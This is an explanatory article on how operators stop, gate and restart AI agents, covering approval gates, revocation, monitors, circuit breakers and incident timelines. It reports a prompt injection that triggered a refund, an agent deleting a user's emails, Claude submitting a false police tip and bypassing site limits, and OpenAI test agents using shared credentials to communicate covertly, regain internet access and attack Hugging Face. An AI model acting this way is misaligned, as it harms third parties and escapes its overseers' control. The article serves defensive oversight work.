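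This behavior depends on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks with two independent changes, such as releasing software and announcing the release, it requested both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also trigger simultaneous requests. A hidden instruction in a support ticket led GPT-4o to request a refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, and the refund went out during the pause every time.

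The tests show that the fault exists, but they are weak evidence of how often it causes harm. Khan designed both the tests and the repair, and wrote the tasks for the main experiments, in which the tools returned prepared answers. The study covers particular versions of six open-source frameworks and no hosted platforms. It also lists 13 public reports of related faults, but none describes an action that took effect while someone was deciding whether to approve it. Khan suggests that operators may not notice when this happens.

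### A gate that admits every action

The repair is a small program called SoundGate, which runs separately from the agent framework. Before a tool changes anything outside the agent, it submits the action to the gate with two identifiers, one for the run and one for the action. The gate checks each submission in this order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
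3. If someone has rejected it, refuse it.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The framework still runs its branches in parallel, but a risky tool action waits at the gate until it is released. Simple lookups skip the gate, so the agent can keep reading in the meantime.

With the gate in place, none of another 1,200 live runs leaked. The gate also blocked every failure that the earlier tests had found in the six frameworks. To check whether it interfered with legitimate work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench conversations with automatic approval. The gate released all 20 changes, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds and a maximum of 3.3. The conversations took about 37 seconds with or without it. If the gate saves each decision to disk before replying, the typical delay is about 7 to 11 milliseconds, which is still far less than the time a person needs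 to approve a change.

This works only if every action goes through the gate. The connecting code is only about 22 lines of Python, but developers have to find every tool that can change something, and any tool they forget bypasses the gate without anyone noticing. Khan therefore added Linux network controls that let the tools connect only to the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed. These controls don't cover local files or messages between programs on the same machine, which need further restrictions.

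### Credentials, networks and machines

An agent with its own key to a service may be able to bypass the gateway. Revoking the key closes that route, but *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that revocation doesn't cover actions the service has already accepted, or permissions and automatic triggers the agent created with the key.

Revocation can also be slow because some services check only whether a token has expired. If a token lasts an hour and the agent acts every ten seconds, it could take up to 360 more actions after the operator revokes it. If tokens last five minutes, the operator can stop renewing them and limit the agent to 30 more actions. However, a failure of the renewal service would soon stop every agent that depends on it.

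A network cut blocks access even to services that nobody remembered to list, but a job already running on a remote service continues. Shutting down the machine also ends local scripts, which would keep running if a kill switch blocked only model access. Neither stop prevents other machines from starting new agents.

In July 2026, according to Zhan and colleagues, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests used shared credentials for a software repository to exchange messages, although they were supposed to be isolated. Halting the experiments and wiping the repository didn't end the activity. Within two days, newly started agents had built another message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. An operator who halts agents in this situation should also revoke the shared credentials and prevent new runs from starting.

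### When other agents have read the bad result

Stopping the agent that made a mistake may not be enough if other agents have already read its output. Zhan and colleagues planted errors in seven-agent workflows and then raised an alarm that named the source. Cancelling only the faulty agent prevented further harmful actions in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling every agent prevented them in all 42 but preserved none of the unaffected work still at risk.

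Emptying the queue of pending actions would have helped little. In one set of runs, the agents had issued only 1 of 76 preventable harmful actions when the alarm came. Agents that had not yet acted on the bad data issued the other 75 later.

The team's own system, Airlock, records which agent reads what, so it can find and stop only the affected work. Its simpler setting prevented further harm in all 42 runs and kept a median of 83 per cent of the unaffected work. A more selective setting, which blocks particular permissions and can leave the rest of an agent running, kept a median of 100 per cent. In the main tests, the selective setting typically applied its blocks within about 0.2 seconds.

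These results come from small systems, and most of the alarms correctly identified the source. With 63 agents, the central record fell far behind, and Airlock prevented further harm in only 1 of 22 runs. Airlock also can't repair an agent's memory. In one smart-home test, an assistant had already stored a wrong schedule, and it gave no correct answers even after Airlock had protected the lamps it controlled.

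### Leaving a safe state

A stop can leave the operator unsure whether an action went through. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to refund $80, and the stop ends the agent before the reply arrives. The customer may get two refunds if another run retries the request, or none if nobody does.

The usual protection is an identifier that stays the same on every attempt, such as "refund for order 1042". The gate or the payment service can then recognize a repeat and refuse it. *Stop Means Stop* describes three ways to create one:

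- **A name chosen by the developer.** This works well if the name is specific. If every refund has the same name, the gate refuses the second customer's refund as a duplicate.
- **A code calculated from the action's details.** Any change in the details produces a new code, so an agent that rewords the refund's description could pay twice.
- **An identifier from the framework.** This fails if the framework issues a new one when it repeats a step.

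A gate that releases each action at most once can't guarantee that the action happens. If the agent crashes after the gate releases a refund but before the tool sends it, the gate will refuse the next attempt. Someone has to check the payment service's records before deciding what to do.

A completed action may need a compensating action, such as a refund for a wrong charge. Sending an email has no real compensating action, since a correction doesn't unsend it. Actions with several stages can also stop halfway. If someone approves a card authorization but rejects the later charge, the authorization remains until someone cancels it.

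SoundGate refuses everything from a cancelled run, including its attempts to clean up. A person or a new run must therefore undo the cancelled run's actions. Each reversal needs its own identifier so that a refund, for example, isn't issued twice. Developers should decide in advance how to reverse each tool's actions and require approval for those they can't reverse.

Returning the agent to an earlier saved state does not replace compensation. When Zhan and colleagues used LangGraph's rollback, it repeated 111 tasks and 25 actions on the outside world.

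To work out what needs repair, investigators need the agent's history, its tool calls and results, any open approvals and the gate's decisions. They also need records from the services the agent used, because an action that the gate released may still have failed. The agent software should save its records continuously, where the agent can't change them. Evidence saved only at the end may be lost. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a fault in which the program crashed after a correct stop and skipped its closing tasks. If the agent is still doing harm, the operator should block its actions first, then copy the evidence and shut down the machine.

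### When the gate itself fails

A gate that stops responding can either block every action or let every action through. Engineers call these choices failing closed and failing open.

SoundGate fails closed. When Khan tried to use it before starting it, and again after killing it in the middle of a session, the tools took no action. After a restart, it still blocked a repeat of an action it had released before the crash. If its saved log is damaged in the middle, the gate won't start until someone repairs the log. This keeps the gate from losing earlier cancellations, but it also stops every agent that depends on the gate.

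Munirathinam made the opposite choice for a tool that displays access warnings in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Operations continue if the tool fails, so its faults can't freeze the whole system. That is reasonable for a warning but dangerous for a check meant to block unsafe actions. Developers should find out what their framework does by default when a check fails, because Zhan and colleagues report that CrewAI lets a tool call proceed after most errors in the code that checks the call.

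The better choice depends on the action. Suppose a gate is down for half an hour, during which agents attempt 100 changes, and blocking each one costs $2 in delays. Blocking them all costs $200. If one change in 10,000 would cause $100,000 of harm that the gate would have prevented, letting them through has an expected cost of

100 × 1/10,000 × $100,000 = $1,000

so the gate should fail closed. If the worst possible error is a wrong label that costs $5 to correct, the expected cost of failing open is only 5 cents, and blocking makes little sense. Sometimes blocking is itself dangerous, for example if an agent has switched off a building's heating and can't switch it back on. Such systems need a manual control that doesn't depend on the gate.

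Running several copies of the gate reduces the downtime. Khan ran three, and when the leading copy was killed, another took over within 1.9 seconds and blocked a repeat of an earlier action. This was a single trial with all three copies on one machine, so it is weak evidence of how the gate would handle a failure of the machine itself. Running the copies in different places would add delay. With a simulated 10-millisecond round trip between them, the median time to admit an action was 21.5 milliseconds.

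## Giving people a stop they can use in time

A gate that can block every action helps only once a person or an automatic rule triggers the stop. A rule can do that in a fraction of a second, but a person first has to learn that something is wrong, and the agent keeps acting in the meantime.

### Adding up the delay

A manual stop takes effect after four delays. The table shows them for an agent that takes five harmful actions a minute, such as sending wrong invoices.

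| Stage | What happens | Minutes | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | A monitor or a customer notices the problem | 2 | 10 |
| Notifying | The alert reaches someone who can act | 10 | 50 |
| Deciding | That person works out whether the alert is real | 30 | 150 |
| Taking effect | The stop reaches the agent's tools | 1 | 5 |
| Total | | 43 | 215 |

If *r* is the number of harmful actions per minute, the total is

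*r* × (*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>notify</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>effect</sub>) = 5 × (2 + 10 + 30 + 1) = 215

A circuit breaker that trips on the tenth harmful action stops the agent after two minutes. Manual detection takes just as long, so the breaker saves the 41 minutes that a manual shutdown takes after detection. In the manual case, detecting the problem twice as fast would prevent only 5 wrong invoices, while cutting the decision from 30 minutes to 10 would prevent 100.

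The comparison makes the breaker look somewhat better than it is, because it assumes that the breaker recognizes every harmful action. If the breaker recognizes one in four, it trips after about 40 harmful actions. The comparison also assumes that harmful actions happen at a steady rate. If the agent starts helpers that make the same mistake, and the rate doubles every ten minutes, about 1,350 harmful actions happen during the 43-minute delay.

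### Which harms a person can stop

If an agent takes *r* harmful actions per minute, an operator who can tolerate *L* of them has *L*/*r* minutes to stop it. The invented figures below illustrate how widely that time can vary.

| Harm | Pace | Tolerable number | Time available | Suitable stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy replies to customers | 2 an hour | 40 | 20 hours | Manual |
| Wrong prices in an online shop | 1 every 5 minutes | 12 | 1 hour | Manual, if someone is on duty |
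| Wrong invoices | 5 a minute | 20 | 4 minutes | Automatic |
| Deletion of the live database | A single action | 0 | None | A block or an approval before the action |

A manual stop can limit harm that builds up slowly and that somebody will notice. Harm that happens quickly needs an automatic stop, and a single disastrous action needs a control that acts before the action happens. People are still useful in the fast cases because they can recognize problems that no rule describes.

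Operators can also give a person more time to respond. A rate limit of one invoice every five minutes would extend the 4 minutes in the table to 100, enough for the 43-minute response. An automatic pause is more effective, because no more wrong invoices go out while someone spends half an hour deciding.

### The inbox that Summer Yue couldn't save from her phone

Any of the four stages can be the slowest. For Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, the last stage was the slowest.

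In February 2026, Yue's email was connected to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini desktop computer. She had told it to confirm with her before acting, but it began deleting her emails, and messages from her phone didn't stop it. In posts reproduced by PC Gamer, she wrote that she had to run to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". She stopped the agent there, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026).

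Yue was watching, so she saw the problem at once without needing an alert, and decided within moments to stop the agent. The rest of the delay occurred because she had no working control within reach.

Yue reported that the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a run's history gets too long, the agent software replaces older messages with a summary. If the summary leaves out "confirm before acting", the model no longer receives that instruction. She said the same workflow had worked for weeks on a "toy inbox". A real inbox probably fills the history much faster, which would explain why the fault hadn't shown up earlier.

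Her attempts to stop the agent had a similar weakness. A typed message such as "do not do that" is only more text for the model. The model may continue anyway, as the models in Munirathinam's tests usually did.

Another user replied, however, that the single word "stop" makes OpenClaw abort its current task, and that a user with several tasks queued must send it several times. Yue's screenshots show variations on the command but never the word by itself. If the reply is right, the software treats that exact word as a command and passes longer phrases to the model as ordinary text. A working stop may therefore have existed, but Yue didn't find it while her emails were disappearing.

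The extent of the damage is uncertain. The AI Incident Database describes an attempt to delete emails, whereas the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, an AI-written summary, reports that hundreds were deleted. PC Gamer also suggests the episode may not have been real, but offers little evidence beyond the missing one-word command.

A better design would have enforced both of Yue's instructions in software. The email tool could have required her approval for every deletion, no matter how the agent summarized its history. A stop button on her phone could have blocked the tool and confirmed that it was blocked. A panicking user shouldn't have to remember the right wording or guess whether silence means the agent has stopped.

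### Harm that goes unnoticed for months

Detection took two minutes in the invoice example, but it can take far longer when nobody is watching. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site for tips about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a false tip, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports.

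The notice came 81 days after the action. That includes whatever time Anthropic took to investigate and report after detecting the action, so detection alone may have been quicker. Still, an agent that took one harmful action a day could have taken 81 in that time. Even when an agent acts slowly, a manual stop is workable only if someone looks at what the agent is doing.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) appeared two days after that notice. It groups the behavior into four categories:

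- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier.

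One of those earlier incidents, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, took even longer to find. It happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August because its first search for such incidents had missed a set of transcripts. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. One person reading a transcript every minute without a break would need more than 900 years to finish, so software has to do nearly all of the detecting at this scale.

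Anthropic's response in October was a partial stop. It cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The models kept running, and tests that don't need the live web could continue. But the company gave up the ability to test agents on real websites, which are hard to imitate well.

A partial stop like this is a good response to slow detection because it prevents a whole class of harm without anyone having to spot the next case. It would have blocked the false tip, which no count of repeated actions could have caught. But it covers only evaluations, and some of the reported behavior occurred in Anthropic's everyday internal use of Claude. Its reset condition is also vague. The access is to stay off until Anthropic is confident that it can control its agents, according to Sizov (2026) on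 the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In the invoice example, deciding takes longer than the other three stages combined. OpenAI set a limit on that stage in August 2026, a month after models in its internal tests attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the rule works:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.
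2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system surfaces the activity.
3. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. If those teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The rule changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose responders receive ten severe alerts. They quickly show that six are false and one is real, but after half an hour they still can't explain the other three. Without the rule, those three runs would probably continue during the investigation, because nobody had shown that anything was wrong. The rule stops all three, and anyone who wants a run to continue has to find evidence that it is safe.

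Under the rule, an hour can pass between the first suspicion and the pause, even if everybody meets the targets, because the alert may take half an hour on top of the rule's 30 minutes. At five harmful actions a minute, that is 300 actions. Agents can also act much faster than their supervisors. During the July incident, one agent gave another six minutes to act.

An hour may still be quick enough for an attack that unfolds over days. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of that kind of behavior, and the next incident may look different.

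The monitors had not been running on those evaluations. OpenAI now requires them whenever a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or evaluations. For its more capable Astra models, it requires them whenever the models use tools, in any setting.

This monitoring is expensive. OpenAI says it costs roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored (the computing power used to run the models), though the share varies a lot between workloads. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) cites experts who estimated that OpenAI spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the July incident. At 20 per cent, the same money would pay for monitoring $20 million to $75 million of inference. False pauses add to the cost, but OpenAI has not said how many it expects.

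### Pausing before the decision

OpenAI's responders investigate first and pause later, so a real attack gets up to 30 extra minutes. They could instead pause at once and resume when they have cleared the alert. Suppose an unnecessary half-hour pause costs $10,000, and half an hour of a real intrusion causes $1 million of damage. By the rule for setting triggers, pausing at once is cheaper if the chance that the alert is real exceeds

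10,000 / (10,000 + 1,000,000) ≈ 1 per cent

An alert serious enough to wake three teams should meet that standard. The argument is weaker if pausing destroys work, as it might in a training run without recent checkpoints.

The rule also depends on people to carry out the pause. OpenAI mentions no timer that would stop the run automatically if nobody answered the page. With one, the run would still pause by default if the responders were asleep or each team assumed another was handling the alert.

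OpenAI is working toward a system of graded responses, with "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as the end goal, but gives no date. Automatic shutdown would skip the notifying and deciding stages. People would review the stop only afterwards, so they could not catch a false alarm before work stopped.

Anthropic already has a narrower version, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A classifier monitors for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Stopping the task before a person reviews it suits a test, because a mistaken stop ends only one task, which someone can run again. Automatically ending a month-long training run, or a service that hospitals depend on, would need much stronger evidence or a gentler first response,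 such as cutting off the network.

### Who may press the button

The person responding to a problem can stop an agent quickly only if they have the authority to do so. If an on-call engineer has to spend ten minutes finding a manager first, the agent in the invoice example sends another 50 wrong invoices. The manager may also know less about the problem than the engineer.

Anyone on duty should be able to stop most agents, but only a few people should be able to restart them, because a mistaken restart lets the harm continue, whereas a mistaken stop usually causes some delay. Fewer people should be able to trigger larger stops, since one careless or malicious employee could otherwise shut down a service for every customer. An operator might let any engineer halt one agent or one customer's group of agents and reserve a complete shutdown for a duty manager, with a deputy who takes over if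 the manager doesn't answer within five minutes.

Operators have to settle this in advance, which Knight Capital had not done. At OpenAI, an internal team noticed unauthorized messages between agents in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant the messages were. The company has since been writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart.

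People with the authority to shut down a system may still not do it, because a shutdown immediately costs the company money and may help its competitors. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, as saying that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch". Mark Nitzberg, of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, adds that people might have to decide before they have all the information.

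Individual engineers feel this pressure as well as companies. If an engineer stops a healthy agent, colleagues can see the lost work and know who caused it, but they may see nothing if the engineer prevents a disaster. A rule like OpenAI's gives responders some protection, because they can point to 30 minutes without a clear answer instead of defending a personal judgement. That protection depends on management's willingness to accept false alarms. If managers question every unnecessary pause, responders will soon start calling doubtful alerts false just before the 30 minutes run out.

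Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School tells Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". The policy should specify who can order a stop, what evidence is enough, and the longest they may take.

### People who approve too many requests

Asking a person to approve each action beforehand avoids the delay, if the framework holds the action until they answer. The weak point is the person's attention. When Anthropic introduced automatic mode in Claude Code, it reported that users approved 93 per cent of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. But someone who has approved nearly every request for weeks has little reason to expect the next one to be dangerous.

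Research on this problem is older than AI agents, and much of it comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies of such systems and found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 per cent of alerts. Many overrides were justified, because the alerts were often irrelevant to the patient.

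The number of alerts itself seems to matter. Ancker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, studied primary care clinicians in the United States. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30 per cent with each additional reminder in the same patient visit, and it also fell when reminders were repeated. The study was observational, so patients with more reminders may have differed in other ways, but the pattern is consistent with alert fatigue.

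People still pay attention to warnings that are usually right and are about a serious danger. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million security warnings in two web browsers. Google Chrome users clicked through about 70 per cent of its warnings about a site's encryption, which often appear on harmless sites, but only about a quarter of its warnings about malicious software and phishing.

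Approval requests from AI agents work better when there are few of them. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and a careful check takes 30 seconds, checking every request takes 100 minutes, and most people will start to skim. If the operator's rules automatically allow harmless actions, such as file searches, and forbid those that are never acceptable, perhaps five requests a day remain. The person could spend two minutes on each and still save an hour and a half. Each request should also show the action's effect, such as "delete 4,000 customer records", because a line of code takes longer to understand and is easier to approve without checking.

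The same fatigue can weaken OpenAI's rule, since responders who mostly see false alarms may find an innocent explanation for the real attack too.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a stop control for "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, as well as safety components of regulated products. The category would not normally include a coding assistant or an agent that sorts a private inbox.

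The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behavior
- remain aware that they may rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
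- interrupt the system through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Requiring a "safe state" is stricter than requiring an off switch, because an agent can halt in the middle of a transaction. A provider would also need an orderly shutdown and compensating actions.

Article 14 doesn't specify how quickly a system must stop or how quickly a person must learn of a problem. It does require effective oversight in proportion to the system's risks and autonomy. That could rule out a stop button that takes effect only after 215 harmful actions, but regulators and courts will have to decide how much delay is acceptable. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so an organization would probably fall short if the employee overseeing a system weren't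 allowed to stop it.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

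## Deciding when a stopped agent may restart

After any stop, a person or a rule has to decide when the agent may run again. An agent restarted while the fault is still there will repeat the harm, perhaps with fewer people watching, but keeping it stopped long after the fault has cleared wastes time it could spend working. Operators use four main reset rules.

| Reset rule | Fault it suits | When it fails |
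|---|---|---|
| After a fixed time | A short overload or network fault | The cause outlasts the wait |
| After successful trial requests | An outage or a broken tool, which fails often | The harm is rare, or a trial can itself do harm |
| When a budget period renews | Ordinary work that used up its allowance | The agent is stuck in a loop |
| After a person has found the cause | Harmful or unexplained actions | Nobody is available, or the person accepts a partial fix |

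The automatic rules are much better when a fault clears without help. If a model provider goes down for four minutes at two in the morning, a breaker that retries can have the agent working again by about five past two. A latched stop would leave it idle until someone arrived at nine. Operators should therefore choose the rule based on why the breaker tripped, and one agent may need all four rules.

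### What a successful trial shows

A breaker in the half-open state, which lets a few trial requests through, relies on a remaining fault showing up in those requests. If the fault affects a share *p* of requests and the trials are independent, the chance that *n* trials all succeed anyway is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Fault that is still present | Trials | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
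| A service fails half its calls | 5 | 3% |
| A tool fails one call in ten | 20 | 12% |
| An agent does harm once in 1,000 runs | 20 | 98% |
| An agent does harm once in 1,000 runs | 2,995 | 5% |

Five successful trials are good evidence that the service has recovered, but even twenty are almost no evidence that the agent has. If an operator starts with a 50 per cent chance that the fault is still there, five successes lower it to 3 per cent for the service, while twenty lower it only to 49.5 per cent for the agent.

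Trials for rare harm belong in a copy of the system that can't affect anything outside it. On a live system, a trial can reveal the harm only by letting it happen, and if the fault is still there, the agent has a 95 per cent chance of doing harm at least once in 2,995 trials.

Operators can also learn more from each trial by replaying the situations in which the agent went wrong. Suppose one run in 800 contains a certain kind of misleading document, and the agent mishandles it 80 per cent of the time, causing harm in one run in 1,000. If the operator tests the agent only on such documents, an agent that still has the fault will pass three tests in a row only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³).

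OpenAI paused access to an internal model built for long tasks after the model took actions its users hadn't wanted. According to a July 2026 post by the company, it then built new evaluations from what had happened, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and restored access under monitoring. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. In one of them, the model logged in to its user's other machines without a good reason and tried to enter some that belonged to other employees, which another company might not consider minor. Replays also cover only situations that somebody has already noticed.

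### A $100 cap that costs $1,100

A daily budget renews whether or not anyone has checked why the agent used it up. Suppose an agent is stuck in a loop under a cap of $100 a day, which renews at midnight. The cap trips every day, and every midnight the agent gets another $100. After eleven days, the reported length of the $47,000 loop between agents, it has spent

11 × $100 = $1,100

The cap worked correctly on each of those days. At $72 an hour, the rate of the all-night search, the agent would use up its allowance by about 1:23 each morning and stay blocked for more than 22 hours. Staff who checked on it during working hours would see an idle agent that was within its budget.

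A longer period makes the renewal more expensive. With a monthly cap of $3,000, a loop that starts about 42 hours before midnight on the last day of the month can use up that month's cap and then the next month's, spending $6,000 in three and a half days. A program that retries automatically after hitting a monthly cap will also resume on the first of the month, even if everyone has forgotten about it.

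The better rule gives the renewed budget to new runs and keeps the run that hit the cap stopped until someone has looked at it. The loop then costs $100. If too many healthy runs hit their caps for staff to check them all, the operator can require a check only when the same task hits its cap two days in a row. The loop then costs $200, which still saves $900. The check can be quick, since a person can usually see whether the agent produced anything for the money.

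### Repeated tripping and resetting

A breaker that waits only briefly before retrying can trip and reset thousands of times a day. If it waits 30 seconds and then lets a single trial through, it allows 2,880 trials a day. These do little damage if the fault is a service that is down, but if each trial sends a wrong invoice, the breaker only limits the agent to two wrong invoices a minute.

The usual remedy is to double the wait after each failed trial. Starting from 30 seconds, the breaker makes its second trial a minute after the first, its third two minutes later, and so on. This cuts the number of trials in a day from 2,880 to 11. Latching the stop after three failed trials cuts it to 3 and, if the latch sends an alert, also notifies a person within about four minutes.

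A breaker can also trip repeatedly because the measured quantity hovers around the limit. Suppose a separate health check measures a service's error rate every minute and gets 52, 48, 51, 47, 53, 49, 30 and 15 per cent. If the breaker trips above 50 per cent and releases below 50, it trips three times in five minutes. Each release lets agents start work that the next trip interrupts.

Engineers avoid this by setting the release threshold well below the trip threshold, which is called hysteresis. A thermostat works the same way, turning the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. If the breaker trips above 50 per cent but releases only below 20, it trips once in the example and stays open until the eighth reading. The release threshold must still be above the agent's normal error rate. If a coding agent gets errors in a quarter of its calls because it runs failing tests, its error rate would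 never fall below 20 per cent and the breaker would never release.

### Fifteen-minute halts on stock exchanges

Stock exchanges have long used fixed-time resets. US exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m., shortly before the market closes.

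The index hit the 7 per cent threshold on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Trading resumed after 15 minutes each time, and the fall never reached 13 per cent. On 9, 12 and 16 March, prices kept falling after the halt, and the index closed down 7.6, 9.5 and 12.0 per cent. On 18 March it recovered slightly and closed down 5.2 per cent. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended, although the exchanges were judging their own system.

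The trading halts gave people time to find out what was happening, withdraw mistaken orders and place new ones, though they didn't remove the cause of the price falls. By contrast, an AI agent that resumes after a 15-minute pause has the same instructions and history, so it will probably make the same choice. A fixed wait helps only if something changes in the meantime, such as an overloaded server catching up or a person stepping in.

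China's experience was much worse. On 4 January 2016, the first trading day under its new breaker, the CSI 300 index of large Chinese companies fell 5 per cent, which triggered a 15-minute halt. About seven minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7 per cent and the market closed for the day. On 7 January the same thing happened within half an hour of the opening, and this time the fall reached 7 per cent only a minute or two after the halt ended. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

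The small gap between the two thresholds was part of the problem. After the first US halt, prices can fall by another 6 percentage points before trading stops again, but the Chinese rule left only 2. Traders who expected the market to close also had a reason to sell before it did, and their selling pushed prices toward the limit, which economists call the magnet effect.

An operator who sets one limit for pausing an agent and a higher one for shutting it down must choose how far apart to set them. Suppose an agent pauses after 20 deletions in an hour and shuts down after 22. If it resumes within the hour and the count isn't reset, two ordinary deletions will shut it down. Raising the shutdown limit to 60 would let the operator see whether the pause helped. But it would also put 38 more records at risk, so it makes sense only if someone can restore them.

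### OpenAI's restart on 7 July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face came after OpenAI had stopped and restarted the evaluations that led to it. This table shows what staff noticed and what they decided. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance of this did not become clear to the leaders of the July response |
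| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Agents' heavy activity took down a shared software repository, and responders found signs of administrator-level access | Staff took the repository offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 5–6 July | | Staff blocked the known weaknesses and removed a shared credential from new workloads |
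| 7 July | | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not detect this |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI did not detect this |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | Investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face | OpenAI blocked the evaluation from running at all |

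By 7 July, staff had closed the weaknesses they knew about and reported the security flaw to the software's developer, so they had reason to think they had dealt with it. Rebuilding the repository also happened to wipe the message board. But the fix didn't address why agents kept trying to reach the internet and one another. The agents were doing both again within about a day, and they continued for 11 days before an alert exposed them.

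A trial period might not have prevented the mistake. In the first episode, the outage came more than five weeks after the signs in late May, so if OpenAI had restarted the evaluations for a week and checked only that the repository stayed up, the trial could easily have succeeded. A useful trial would have had to look for messages between agents and for unexpected internet access, both of which one team already knew about.

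*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely agrees. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its accompanying blog post says they "should have".

Better monitoring would have shortened the episode. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in began on 11 July. That puts the page at about 10 July, at least nine days before the actual alert. If OpenAI had switched the monitors on only when it resumed the evaluations, they would have shortened a bad restart but not prevented it.

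The decision of 27 June shows that the page also has to lead to a stop. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, a pause is now the default, and the company is building a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page.

### The staged return to training

OpenAI was much more cautious after the second stop. According to OpenAI, it first paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It moved safety and alignment work to more secure environments first.

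Many workloads were still paused on 18 August, and OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI restricted the model mainly responsible for the attack more strictly, ending all training and use of it on 25 July and moving its stored copies into restricted storage. Staff had reported that all workloads using this family of models were shut down by 23 July, but six days later they found another version still running.

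A staged return limits the damage from a wrong decision, but it can't guarantee that each decision is right. In September, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The company had resumed training by late October, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

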